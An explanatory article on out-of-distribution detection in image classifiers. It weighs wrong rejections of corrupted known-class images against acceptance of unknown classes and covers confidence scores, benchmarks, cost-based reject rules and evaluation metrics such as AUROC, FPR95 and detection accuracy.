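# The trade-off between rejecting unknown classes and accepting corrupted images of known classes

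## What are the two errors, and how can one threshold cause both?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting the network until its answers match the labels. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), explains that most classifiers rely on a closed-world assumption, which is that the pictures they receive in use come from the same distribution as the training pictures. This assumption fails in an open world, where users of a food app upload selfies and a car whose classifier was trained on sunny scenes drives into snow.

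*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem for a driving system with three pictures: a car on a sunny day, a car in the snow, and a deer, which is not among the system's labels. The system should label the first two pictures "car" and decline to label the third, perhaps handing control to the driver. One possible error is a wrong rejection, in which the system rejects the snowy car even though it would have labelled it correctly. The other is to accept the deer and label it "car". A system that never rejects anything avoids wrong rejections but mislabels every deer. If it instead rejects whatever looks unusual, it will be unusable in winter because it will reject cars in the snow.

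### Known classes, unknown classes and corrupted images

A known class is one that the classifier learned from its training labels, and any other class is unknown. The distinction depends on the list of labels, not on how rare or strange the object is. Deer are unknown to the driving system above, but they are known to a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that researchers often use for such experiments.

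The snowy car and the deer are examples of two kinds of change between training and use. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in how images look that leaves the relation between image and label the same, and semantic shift as the appearance of classes that the training set lacked. If X is the image and Y is its label, covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Semantic shift adds new values of Y, and it also changes P(X) because new objects look different from old ones. Both shifts therefore change P(X), which is one reason they are hard to tell apart from the image alone.

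The phrase "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both shifts, which makes the field's terms confusing. "OOD generalisation" means labelling known classes correctly despite a covariate shift, while "OOD detection" usually means flagging unknown classes. Spratling (2025), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, avoids the phrase for this reason and refers to known and unknown classes instead. His more basic objection is that distance from the training images is the wrong criterion. An ideal classifier would recognise a known object however unusual the image, and would reject an unknown object even if the image closely resembled the training set.

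Corruption is the form of covariate shift that researchers can produce most easily, because a program can add it to any photograph. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

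- noise: Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness
- digital: changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, making 75 corruptions. CIFAR-10-C is the version for CIFAR-10. Every corrupted image keeps its original label, even when heavy fog hides much of the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on.

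What they measure is average accuracy over corruptions. If C is the set of corruptions, c one of them, and g(x) the label that the classifier gives to image x, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(g(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

the chance of a correct label after a randomly drawn corruption. Adversarial robustness is a different quantity, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could design against one particular classifier.

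Corruption lowers accuracy considerably. Spratling trained a ResNet-18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. It labelled 94.5% of clean test images correctly and 74.6% of corrupted ones. Progress on clean images also carried over only partly to corrupted ones. ResNet-50, a stronger design, made 55% as many errors as the older AlexNet on clean ImageNet pictures, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that its error on corrupted pictures was 77% of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 types of corruption.

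### From image to probabilities

A neural network processes an image in layers. The first layer computes a set of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers from the second-to-last layer are called the features of the image x, written h(x). They describe the image compactly, and images of the same class tend to have features that are close together.

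The final layer turns the features into one number per known class, called a logit. For class c,

$$z_c(x) = w_c^{\top} h(x) + b_c,$$

where the weights w and the offset b come from training. A high logit means that the features match what the network learned about that class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

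The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

The probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, with no share left for "none of these". For a picture of a deer, all the probability is therefore split among car, bus and bicycle. The exponential also magnifies differences between logits, so a lead of 3 becomes a probability ratio of about 20 to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and on average it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

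### Adding the option to refuse

To let a classifier reject an image, engineers compute a confidence score s(x) for each image x and set a rejection threshold t. The system accepts the image and returns the predicted label if s(x) is at least t; otherwise it rejects the image.

Researchers usually set the threshold using clean images of known classes. Spratling, for example, sets it so that the system accepts 95% of the clean test images that the classifier labels correctly, and therefore wrongly rejects the other 5%. He then applies the same threshold to everything else. Because this procedure uses no corrupted images or unknown classes, it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate on either.

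Any number computed from the image can serve as the score. Three have shaped the field.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** The simplest choice is the probability of the winning class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x).$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". The score can be useful despite the 91% for noise, because a threshold needs only a difference between scores. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average MSP was 72% on photographs of scenes from outside its classes. This was far too high to be read as a probability, but low enough compared with the scores of known images to separate the two groups well. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the MSP to find known images that the classifier mislabels, so a low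 score does not distinguish an unfamiliar object from a hard picture of a familiar one.

**The energy score.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the logits before the softmax and compute

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c(x)}.$$

This score is the negative of what they call the energy, with the temperature parameter in the full formula set to 1. Known images tend to score high because ordinary training raises the logit of the correct class, and that logit dominates the sum on training images.

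The two scores are closely related:

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c z_c(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

MSP depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of (6, 1, 0) and (16, 11, 10) give the same MSP, while their energy scores differ by 10. *TriScore* (2026), which still builds on the energy score, attributes the energy score's frequent advantage over MSP on large datasets to this information about the scale of the logits. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, an unknown class for that network, had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six sets of unknown images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of known images, the system accepted on average 51% of unknown images with MSP and 33% with energy. The known images in that comparison were all clean, so it doesn't show what happens to corrupted ones.

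**The Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, skip the logits and work with the features. They treat the training images of each class as a cloud of points in feature space, with the class average μ at its centre, and assume that all the clouds have the same shape, which a covariance matrix Σ describes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest centre:

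$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose there are two features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the centre along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. An image can therefore score badly because of an unusual value in a feature that hardly affects the label.

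Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the unknown images and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. MSP rejected 32% of the unknown images, and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. Slightly adjusting the input image and combining scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%. The known images were again clean.

### Three images and one threshold

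An invented example shows how both errors arise together. A classifier is trained to recognise cars, buses and bicycles. It receives a clear photograph of a car, a photograph of a car in heavy snow, and a photograph of a tractor, which is an unknown class. The logits below are in the order car, bus, bicycle.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Energy score | Correct treatment | Result with an MSP threshold of 0.8 |
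|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, clean | (6, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 6.01 | accept | accepted |
| Car in snow | (2.5, 1.2, 0.8) | 0.69 | 2.88 | accept | refused |
| Tractor | (4, 1, 0.5) | 0.93 | 4.08 | refuse | accepted as "car" |

For the snowy car, the exponentials of the logits are 12.18, 3.32 and 2.23. They add up to 17.73, and 12.18 divided by 17.73 is 0.69. "Car" still has the highest probability by a wide margin, so the label would have been right. The snow has weakened the evidence for a car and slightly raised the logits for bus and bicycle, which lowers the MSP. The tractor has wheels, a body and a windscreen, and it resembles a car far more than a bus or a bicycle. Its MSP is high because its logits for those two classes are low compared with its logit for car.

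With the threshold at 0.8, the system makes both errors. At 0.69 or below, it accepts the snowy car but still accepts the tractor. Above 0.93, it rejects the tractor but still rejects the snowy car, and above 0.99 it also rejects the clean car. Every threshold causes at least one error because the snowy car, which the system should accept, scores lower than the tractor, which it should reject. Rescaling the score would not help because it keeps the images in the same order. The energy score does not help in this case either, since it also ranks the tractor above the snowy car. To fix both errors, the snowy car must score higher than the tractor, which requires either a score that uses other information or a network that produces different features and logits.

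In real test sets of thousands of images, the scores of corrupted known images and unknown objects partly overlap, so moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Evaluators summarise the overlap with measures such as AUROC, the probability that a random image that should be accepted scores higher than a random image that should be rejected. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that there is disagreement about which images should be accepted, because some corruptions make a prediction unreliable.

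### Two conjectures

If unknown classes and corrupted images of known classes receive overlapping scores, moving a single threshold through the overlap necessarily reduces one error and increases the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether a method that improves rejection of unknown classes damages acceptance of corrupted images, or the reverse. Spratling offers a conjecture in each direction.

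The first concerns methods for refusing unknown classes. Spratling writes that "it is not hard to imagine" such methods also rejecting images of known classes, especially corrupted ones, which look different from the training set. In the example, a change that lowered the tractor's score to 0.5 might lower the snowy car's to 0.4. In support, he cites Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022) and *Interaction of Generalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection Capabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Klaiber Aboitiz, Legenstein and Özdenizci, 2023).

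Conversely, Spratling argues, without a citation, that a model that tolerates changes in appearance is "likely to classify more images of unknown objects with high certainty". A network that has learned to recognise a car through snow, blur and noise has learned to disregard many visual differences, and some of those might be the ones that separate a tractor from a car.

Neither conjecture implies the other, and both rest on plausibility. In the same passage, Spratling notes a result that gives reason for doubt. Vaze and colleagues found in 2022 that classifiers with higher accuracy on clean images are generally better at detecting unknown classes. If better features help with both tasks, a network could get better at accepting snowy cars and rejecting tractors at the same time.

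For years few researchers tested for such trade-offs, because research on the two abilities developed separately. Bai and colleagues say the two problems were "pursued independently", and suggest that this is unsurprising because the goals seem to conflict. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both the 2016 paper on MSP and the 2019 paper on ImageNet-C, yet the two lines of work used different tests. The corruption benchmark counts wrong labels and gives the model no option to refuse. The usual detection tests take their known images from the clean test set and measure whether images are accepted or refused, but not whether the accepted images get the right label. A method could therefore lead on one set of tests and fail badly on the other without anyone noticing.

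The separation has since narrowed. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes tests in which the detector should accept shifted images of known classes, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the 15 corruptions at their highest severity to both known and unknown images. But *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) still describes the interplay between detectors and modern training for accuracy and generalisation as under-explored.

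## When is it wrong to reject a corrupted image?

Researchers can't count wrong rejections until they decide which corrupted images a system should accept, and they disagree about this. Some would accept every image of a known class. Others would flag at least some corrupted images, even if the classifier labels them correctly. A third group would accept an image only if the classifier in use labels it correctly.

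### Accepting every image of a known class

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that detectors should accept corrupted images of known classes. Earlier tests of detectors either left out images with a covariate shift or treated them as ones to reject. In their view, this contradicts the primary goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training distribution.

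One benchmark simulates a system that learns to identify COVID-19 from chest X-rays in a single Spanish image bank. In the test, the system should also accept 375 X-rays from two other sources, but reject bone X-rays and CT scans, which none of its labels fit. The practical argument for accepting X-rays from other sources is strong, since a hospital could hardly use a diagnostic program that rejected X-rays because they came from a different machine. The object-recognition benchmark likewise treats CIFAR-10-C as a set of images to accept.

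A system can accept an image and still label it incorrectly. All 375 X-rays from other sources show infected patients, so a system that accepted every one and labelled every patient healthy would get a perfect acceptance score.

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) measured how often classifiers label images correctly when the style of the images changes. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 24% of sketches of its known classes, and 36% of a mixed set of renditions such as art and cartoons. If it accepted all of these images, most of its labels would be wrong. The largest version they tested of CLIP, a model trained on a very broad collection of captioned images, correctly labelled 60% of the sketches and 88% of the renditions. These style changes are more drastic than a light blur, but the results show that the case for accepting everything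 depends on how accurate the classifier is.

### Flagging images that no longer support the task

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* argues that a classifier should not generalise to every covariate shift. When a shift hides, distorts or removes the visual cues that a task depends on, the task can become ill-posed because the image no longer contains enough information to determine the answer. The network may still label the image with high confidence, and even correctly, but the user has no reason to trust a label that is right by coincidence. The system should therefore flag the image whether or not the label is right. The paper does not apply this argument to all corruption. It describes a continuum from benign corruptions to artefacts that invalidate the task, and accepts that no universal boundary separates them.

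A classifier is more likely to be right by coincidence when there are few classes. If malignant and benign skin lesions were equally common, random guesses between the two would be right half the time, compared with about once in 1,000 for random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Skin lesions are also the paper's main medical case. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on photographs free of ink, rulers and colour charts, then tested them on photographs of skin marked with ink. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and by 9 points with black ink. A clinic can't filter out such photographs by their metadata, which doesn't record the ink, and privacy rules make it hard to collect training images of every possible artefact. These results are good evidence that ink makes the networks' labels less reliable, but weaker evidence that the task has become ill-posed, since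 a mark beside a lesion may leave the lesion fully visible to a dermatologist.

Even where flagging is the right policy, detectors may flag the wrong images. In the paper, most of the 40 detection methods tested found an artefact more easily when its colour resembled the object that the classifier had learned to examine. For red lesions, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC with red ink than with black. The researchers suggest that changes of colour lie mostly along directions in which the training features already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Across ink colours, the classifier's loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well the detector found the ink (r = 0.39).

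Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, give reasons to flag an image other than a wrong label. A user may want to know that an image is computer-generated even if the classifier labels it correctly, and a security team may want to know about an attack that failed. Some pictures have no single right label even though every object in them is known. For example, a system that looks for dangerous objects could label a photograph of a knife and a hat as "hat" and pass it as safe. They add that raising a warning may be easier than finding the correct label. Many detectors also leave the classifier unchanged, whereas training for robustness may reduce accuracy on clean images, though they note that researchers have not reached a consensus on this. Most of these reasons justify a warning in special cases and give little support for flagging an ordinary photograph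 with some noise or snow in it.

Their benchmark, BROAD, nevertheless includes four ImageNet-C corruptions (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness) at the highest severity. In one test, the detector should flag every corrupted image, so rejecting one that the classifier labels correctly counts as a success. The other test leaves out such images and measures how well the detector separates mislabelled corrupted images from correctly labelled clean ones.

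The same result can be good or bad depending on the definition. With a ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 91% for telling corrupted images from clean ones, but only 74% for telling unknown classes from known ones. With a vision transformer, a newer network design, the figures were 84% and 96%. The ResNet's 91% is good if the aim is to flag all corruption, but a serious fault by the standard of Yang and colleagues, because it means the system reacts more strongly to snow and noise than to new objects.

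Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) still support the broad view of detection, that it is important to detect covariate shifts as well as semantic ones. Their paper, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses BROAD to test detectors on both.

### Judging by the classifier's own label

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, consider it unreasonable to accept all shifted images or to reject them all. A classifier handles some of them reliably, and the risk comes from the ones it mislabels. In their "human-centric" evaluation, a detector should keep an image if the classifier's label matches what a person would expect, and otherwise reject it. In practice, the expected label is the one human annotators gave the image in the dataset. The criterion also applies to clean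 images, so the detector should reject a clean picture of a cat if the classifier labels it "dog".

Averly and Chao state the same criterion formally. For a classifier f and an image x of true class y, the correct decision z is

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x) \neq y. \end{cases}$$

Images of unknown classes always get −1 (reject). Accepting every known-class image is a special case, correct when the classifier labels all of them correctly. Rejecting every shifted image is another, correct when the classifier labels every clean image correctly and every shifted one incorrectly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* cites Averly and Chao among works that treat covariate shifts as out-of-distribution, but they would reject a shifted image of a known class only if the classifier mislabelled it.

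The criterion for which images to accept can change which detector looks best. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm, a score that uses the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50. MSP's FPR95 was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's when all clean validation images counted as images to accept, but 16.6% better when only those the network classified correctly counted. MSP gives low scores to misclassified images, which counts against it in the conventional test. Averly and Chao found that MSP was also generally the best of five scores at separating correctly classified shifted images from misclassified ones.

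Photographs from a real camera are also evidence against accepting or rejecting every corrupted image. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them under different lighting and camera settings, producing 202,000 pictures. Under most of the detection scores they examined, these pictures spread across the whole range from typical known images to typical unknown ones. Any rule that treats them all the same way will therefore make many errors, and Baek and colleagues prefer Averly and Chao's criterion. They also report that some pictures had lost essential visual features. If a model labeled one of those correctly, it would be largely by luck, but under the criterion the label should still be accepted.

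### Three test images

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a lightly blurred picture of a cat, but a weaker classifier labels the same picture "dog". Noise has degraded another photograph of a cat so badly that people can't tell what it shows.

| Image | Accept every known class | Flag images that no longer support the task | Accept only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly blurred cat, labelled "cat" | accept | accept, if the classifier is reliable on such blur | accept |
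| Same picture, labelled "dog" | accept | reject, if the classifier is unreliable on such blur | reject |
| Cat that people can't recognise | accept | reject | accept if the label happens to be "cat" |

Accepting the "dog" label can reasonably be defended, even though it looks like an obvious mistake. The picture is clear enough, so the classifier is at fault and engineers should improve it. This defence fails for the unrecognisable cat, because no improvement to the classifier can recover information that the image has lost. The correct-label criterion also does badly here, since it accepts or rejects the image depending on whether the classifier makes a lucky guess. Only the policy of flagging images that no longer support the task rejects this picture whatever its label, but it requires a way to identify such images.

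### Grading corruption by human accuracy

A 2026 proposal could supply part of the answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grade distortions by how far they reduce human accuracy. The settings that produce a distortion are a poor guide, because the same step on two scales can make very different demands on a viewer. Xu and colleagues used existing data in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, under 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. For each combination they computed a version of an effect size known as Glass's Δ:

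$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

Here l is the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p. The numerator is the average l for distorted pictures minus the average l for undistorted ones, and the denominator is the standard deviation of l for undistorted pictures. For example, if accuracy fell from about 95% to about 70%, the average log-odds would fall from 2.94 to 0.85. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ would be about −4.2.

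Statistical clustering of these scores produced four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. The extreme group consists of the conditions in which people did no better than chance, which is one in 16. People did better than chance in the other 54 of the 65 conditions.

Xu and colleagues designed the scale to compare human and machine errors, not to decide which images a system should reject. If evaluators used it for rejection, they could identify the extreme conditions in which people can't recognise the cat. They could then drop those conditions from their tests, or count them as images to reject, and stop penalising detectors for refusing them. The scale wouldn't resolve whether a detector should reject a blurred cat that a weak classifier labels "dog", because people find that picture easy. It also grades whole conditions, with four participants in each, so it can't identify which individual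 pictures remain readable. For skin lesions, the relevant viewers would be dermatologists.

### Weighing the costs

Evaluators know afterwards whether a label was right, but when an image arrives, the system can at best estimate how likely its label is to be right. Whether it makes sense to reject the image depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose that sending an image to a person for review costs 1, returning a wrong label for a known class costs 5, and accepting an unknown object costs 10. A correct label costs nothing. Let u be the chance that the image shows an unknown class, and r the chance that the label is right if the class is known. The expected cost of accepting the image is

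$$10u + 5(1-u)(1-r).$$

The system should accept when this is less than 1, the cost of review. For an image with a 5% chance of being unknown, the first term is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the label is 90% reliable, the second term is 5 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.475 and the total is 0.975, so accepting costs slightly less than review. If the label is only 70% reliable, the second term rises to 1.425 and the total to 1.925, so the system should reject. The two options cost the same at a reliability of about 89.5%.

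A correct decision to reject can therefore involve many wrong rejections. Among 1,000 images of the 70% kind, about 50 show unknown objects, 285 would get a wrong label and 665 would get the right one. Reviewing all of them costs 1,000, and accepting all of them costs 1,925. Reviewing costs less, but it means rejecting the 665 images that would have been labeled correctly. These are wrong rejections in the ordinary sense, but the system could not tell these images from the rest.

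The rule also covers lucky guesses. If the classifier can do no better than chance on an unrecognisable picture, the expected loss from labelling it is 2.5 with two equally likely classes and 4.5 with ten. The system should reject the picture in both cases, even when the guess would have been right. By contrast, accepting the "dog" label was reasonable, despite the bad outcome, if the weaker classifier is usually right about pictures that look like this one and receive such a score.

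The answer depends on the costs, so a program that sorts holiday photographs could rightly accept a blurred image that a cancer-screening program could rightly reject. If a wrong label costs 50 instead of 5, as it might in a clinic, the image with a 5% chance of being unknown should be accepted only if its label is about 98.9% reliable. If a wrong label costs no more than a review and unknown objects never appear, the system should accept everything.

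The version of this rule without unknown classes dates from 1970, when Chow showed that a classifier should abstain if the expected penalty for its label exceeds the penalty for rejection (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021). With the penalties above, the classifier should reject any label that is less than 80% likely to be correct.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a general rule that includes unknown classes. They allow separate costs for rejecting a known image (ε₁), accepting an unknown one (ε₂) and rejecting an unknown one (ε₃). The best policy is to accept when

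$$R(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} < \varepsilon_1.$$

R(x) is the expected cost of a wrong label if the class is known, and π is the share of all images that are unknown. The last ratio compares the image's probability among unknown images, p_O, with its probability among known ones, p_I. With costs of 1, 10 and 1, this gives the same decisions as the worked example.

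The formula adds the risk of a wrong label to the evidence for an unknown class. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form and show why MSP with a fixed threshold can't replace it. If an image fits all ten known classes equally well, its MSP is 0.1 whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 99%. A high MSP can also mislead. In the worked example, a chance of more than 10% that the image is unknown justifies rejecting it, even if the label would certainly be right for a known class.

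The rule can be hard to apply. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that the cost of rejection is difficult to set when it is in different units from the cost of errors, for example when rejections are measured in minutes of a doctor's time and errors in missed tumours. Franc and colleagues propose that engineers instead choose a minimum share of known images to accept and a maximum share of unknown images to accept, then minimise the errors among accepted known images. The best rule again combines the same two quantities.

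The probabilities are a bigger problem. Engineers rarely have a representative sample of the unknown objects a system will meet, so they must estimate p_O indirectly or make assumptions about it. For corrupted images, the choice of images used to estimate p_I matters just as much. If engineers use only clean training images, p_I will be very low for a snowy car. The ratio p_O/p_I can then be so large that the system rejects the car as unknown, however reliable its predicted label is.

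## How can both errors be measured together?

Evaluators must decide which corrupted images a system should accept, then measure how many of those images it rejects and how many unknown objects it accepts at the same threshold. AUROC and FPR95, the usual measures in detection research, do not provide both numbers. Several alternatives come closer, but most combine the two errors in a way that can hide one of them.

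### AUROC and FPR95

Both measures treat detection as a choice between accepting and rejecting. For a threshold t, they use two rates:

$$\text{TPR}(t) = \frac{\text{images to accept that score at least } t}{\text{all images to accept}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = \frac{\text{images to reject that score at least } t}{\text{all images to reject}}.$$

FPR95 is the false positive rate (FPR) when the true positive rate (TPR) is 95%, where "positive" means accepted. To find it, evaluators lower the threshold until TPR reaches 95%. With 10,000 clean photographs of known classes, the threshold is the score that 9,500 of them reach. If 3,000 out of 10,000 unknown objects also reach it, FPR95 is 30%.

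AUROC does not require a choice of threshold. As the threshold t falls from the highest score to the lowest, both rates rise from 0 to 1, and plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the chance that a random image that should be accepted scores higher than a random image that should be rejected. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random scores give about 50%.

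Suppose two clean pictures of cars have MSPs of 0.99 and 0.90, while a tractor has 0.93 and a deer 0.60. The car scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a car and an unknown object, so the AUROC is 75%. If the model should also accept the car in snow, which has an MSP of 0.69, there are two more pairs. The snowy car scores higher than the deer but lower than the tractor, so the car now scores higher in four of six pairs, and the AUROC falls to 67%.

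### What the usual tests leave out

The usual detection test uses only clean images of known classes, so its result would be the 75%. The separate accuracy test on corrupted images doesn't let the system reject any image, so wrongly rejecting the snowy car affects neither result.

AUROC and FPR95 also don't measure whether accepted images are labelled correctly. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that AUROC covers only the choice between known and unknown. Spratling gives the extreme case of a system that rejects unknown classes well but labels every accepted image at random. It would score highly on both measures but be useless in practice.

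Spratling also objects that FPR95 uses a separate threshold for each set of unknown images, but this is only sometimes true. The threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so it stays the same if the score and the known images do. But researchers tune some methods' settings separately for each unknown dataset, which changes the scores and therefore the threshold. A system in use has to work with one setting, since nobody knows in advance which kind of unknown object will come next.

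AUROC is also easy to misread, because an AUROC of 90% doesn't mean that a network rejects 90% of unknown objects. For his standard CIFAR-10 network, Spratling found AUROCs of 92% for textures, 96% for house numbers and 89% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. With one threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified clean images, the same network rejected only 74.6% of the images from these three sets. Spratling concludes that the standard measures grossly overestimate performance in the real world.

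### Reporting accuracy next to FPR95

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy on corrupted images alongside FPR95 for unknown classes. This requires no new measure and shows whether a new method has improved one ability while worsening the other, but it can still miss wrong rejections entirely.

Two systems could each label 750 of 1,000 corrupted images correctly and have an FPR95 of 30%, yet differ widely in how many of those 750 images they reject. At the threshold used to calculate FPR95, the first might accept 700 of them and the second 400, so the first would wrongly reject 7% and the second 47%. Accuracy and FPR95 can miss this difference because the threshold depends on clean images and neither metric measures the scores of corrupted images.

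### Counting corrupted images as images to accept

Full-spectrum evaluation adds corrupted images to the detection test as images to accept. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, includes such a test. Evaluators compute AUROC and FPR95 as before, still without using the predicted labels. If a detector gives corrupted images low scores, its AUROC falls, as in the example of the snowy car.

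The result also depends on how many images of each kind the test contains. When evaluators pool several sets of known images and compare them with the same unknown images, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\text{AUROC}_k,$$

where n_k is the number of images in set k and n is the total. In the DIGITS benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the classifier learns from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images to accept are 10,000 more from MNIST, 26,032 house numbers and 9,298 digits from another collection, USPS. House numbers were unknown to the CIFAR-10 network, but they are known here because the labels are digits. Shifted images make up about 78% of the images to accept, and house numbers alone make up 57%.

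These weights come from the sizes of existing datasets and do not reflect how often a system would meet each kind of image. If a detector had an AUROC of 98% with the MNIST images and 60% with the shifted ones, the pooled result would be 68%, whereas equal weights would give 79%. The unknown side has the same problem because one of its groups contains 36,500 scene photographs, compared with 20,000 images from its two object collections combined.

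Pooling affects FPR95 differently because it moves the threshold. In DIGITS, a system can't accept 95% of all the known images without accepting at least 93.6% of the shifted ones. If the shifted images score low, the threshold has to fall to accept them, which also lets in more unknown objects. With a threshold fixed on clean images, those low-scoring shifted images would be wrongly rejected instead. That threshold would also be easier to use in practice, since setting it doesn't require shifted images, such as snow pictures, that engineers may not have.

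Yang and colleagues also measure how well each detector separates shifted known images from ordinary ones. If the aim is to accept both, the ideal AUROC is about 50%, meaning the shift does not systematically raise or lower the score. This check is useful because it needs no unknown classes, but it can't show whether the images that score low are the ones the classifier mislabels.

### Counting every outcome at one threshold

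Zhu and colleagues turn their criterion, that a system should accept only correctly labelled images, into a count of errors. The classifier labels every image first, including those the system will reject. Each image then has one of six outcomes:

| Image | Predicted label | If accepted | If rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | right | correct (TP) | wrong rejection (FN) |
| Known class | wrong | error (FP) | correct (TN) |
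| Unknown class | always wrong | error (FP) | correct (TN) |

The detection error rate (DER) is the share of all images that the system handles wrongly:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{FN + FP}{TP + FN + FP + TN}.$$

The detection accuracy rate (DAR) that Spratling reports is simply 1 − DER. For unknown classes, DAR is the share of images rejected. For corrupted images it combines three quantities:

$$\text{DAR}_{\text{corrupted}} = a(1 - w) + (1 - a)\,r.$$

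Here a is accuracy with no rejection, w is the share of correctly labelled images that the system wrongly rejects, and r is the share of mislabelled images that it rejects. If the system never rejects anything, w and r are both 0 and DAR equals ordinary accuracy.

Both versions apply one threshold to every dataset, but Zhu and colleagues set it using correctly labelled training images, while Spratling uses clean test images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have already seen, so a threshold that accepts 95% of training images may reject more than 5% of new ones.

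Their averages also have different weights. Zhu and colleagues average over eight datasets, four of which contain unknown classes, and corrupted images count for one-eighth of the result. Spratling argues that such an average would change whenever someone added another dataset of unknown classes. He averages over five types of data instead: clean, corrupted, adversarial, novel classes, and unrecognisable images such as random noise. Corrupted images then count for one-fifth, and the two types the system should always reject count for two-fifths.

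*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) proposes a similar measure, outlier-aware accuracy, for studying the trade-off between detection and generalisation. This measure also counts the correct labels and correct rejections at a given threshold, then divides the total by the number of test images.

### A better average with more wrong rejections

An invented example shows what such an average can hide. A system receives 1,000 corrupted images, 750 of which it would label correctly, and 1,000 images of unknown classes. Its engineers compare two thresholds.

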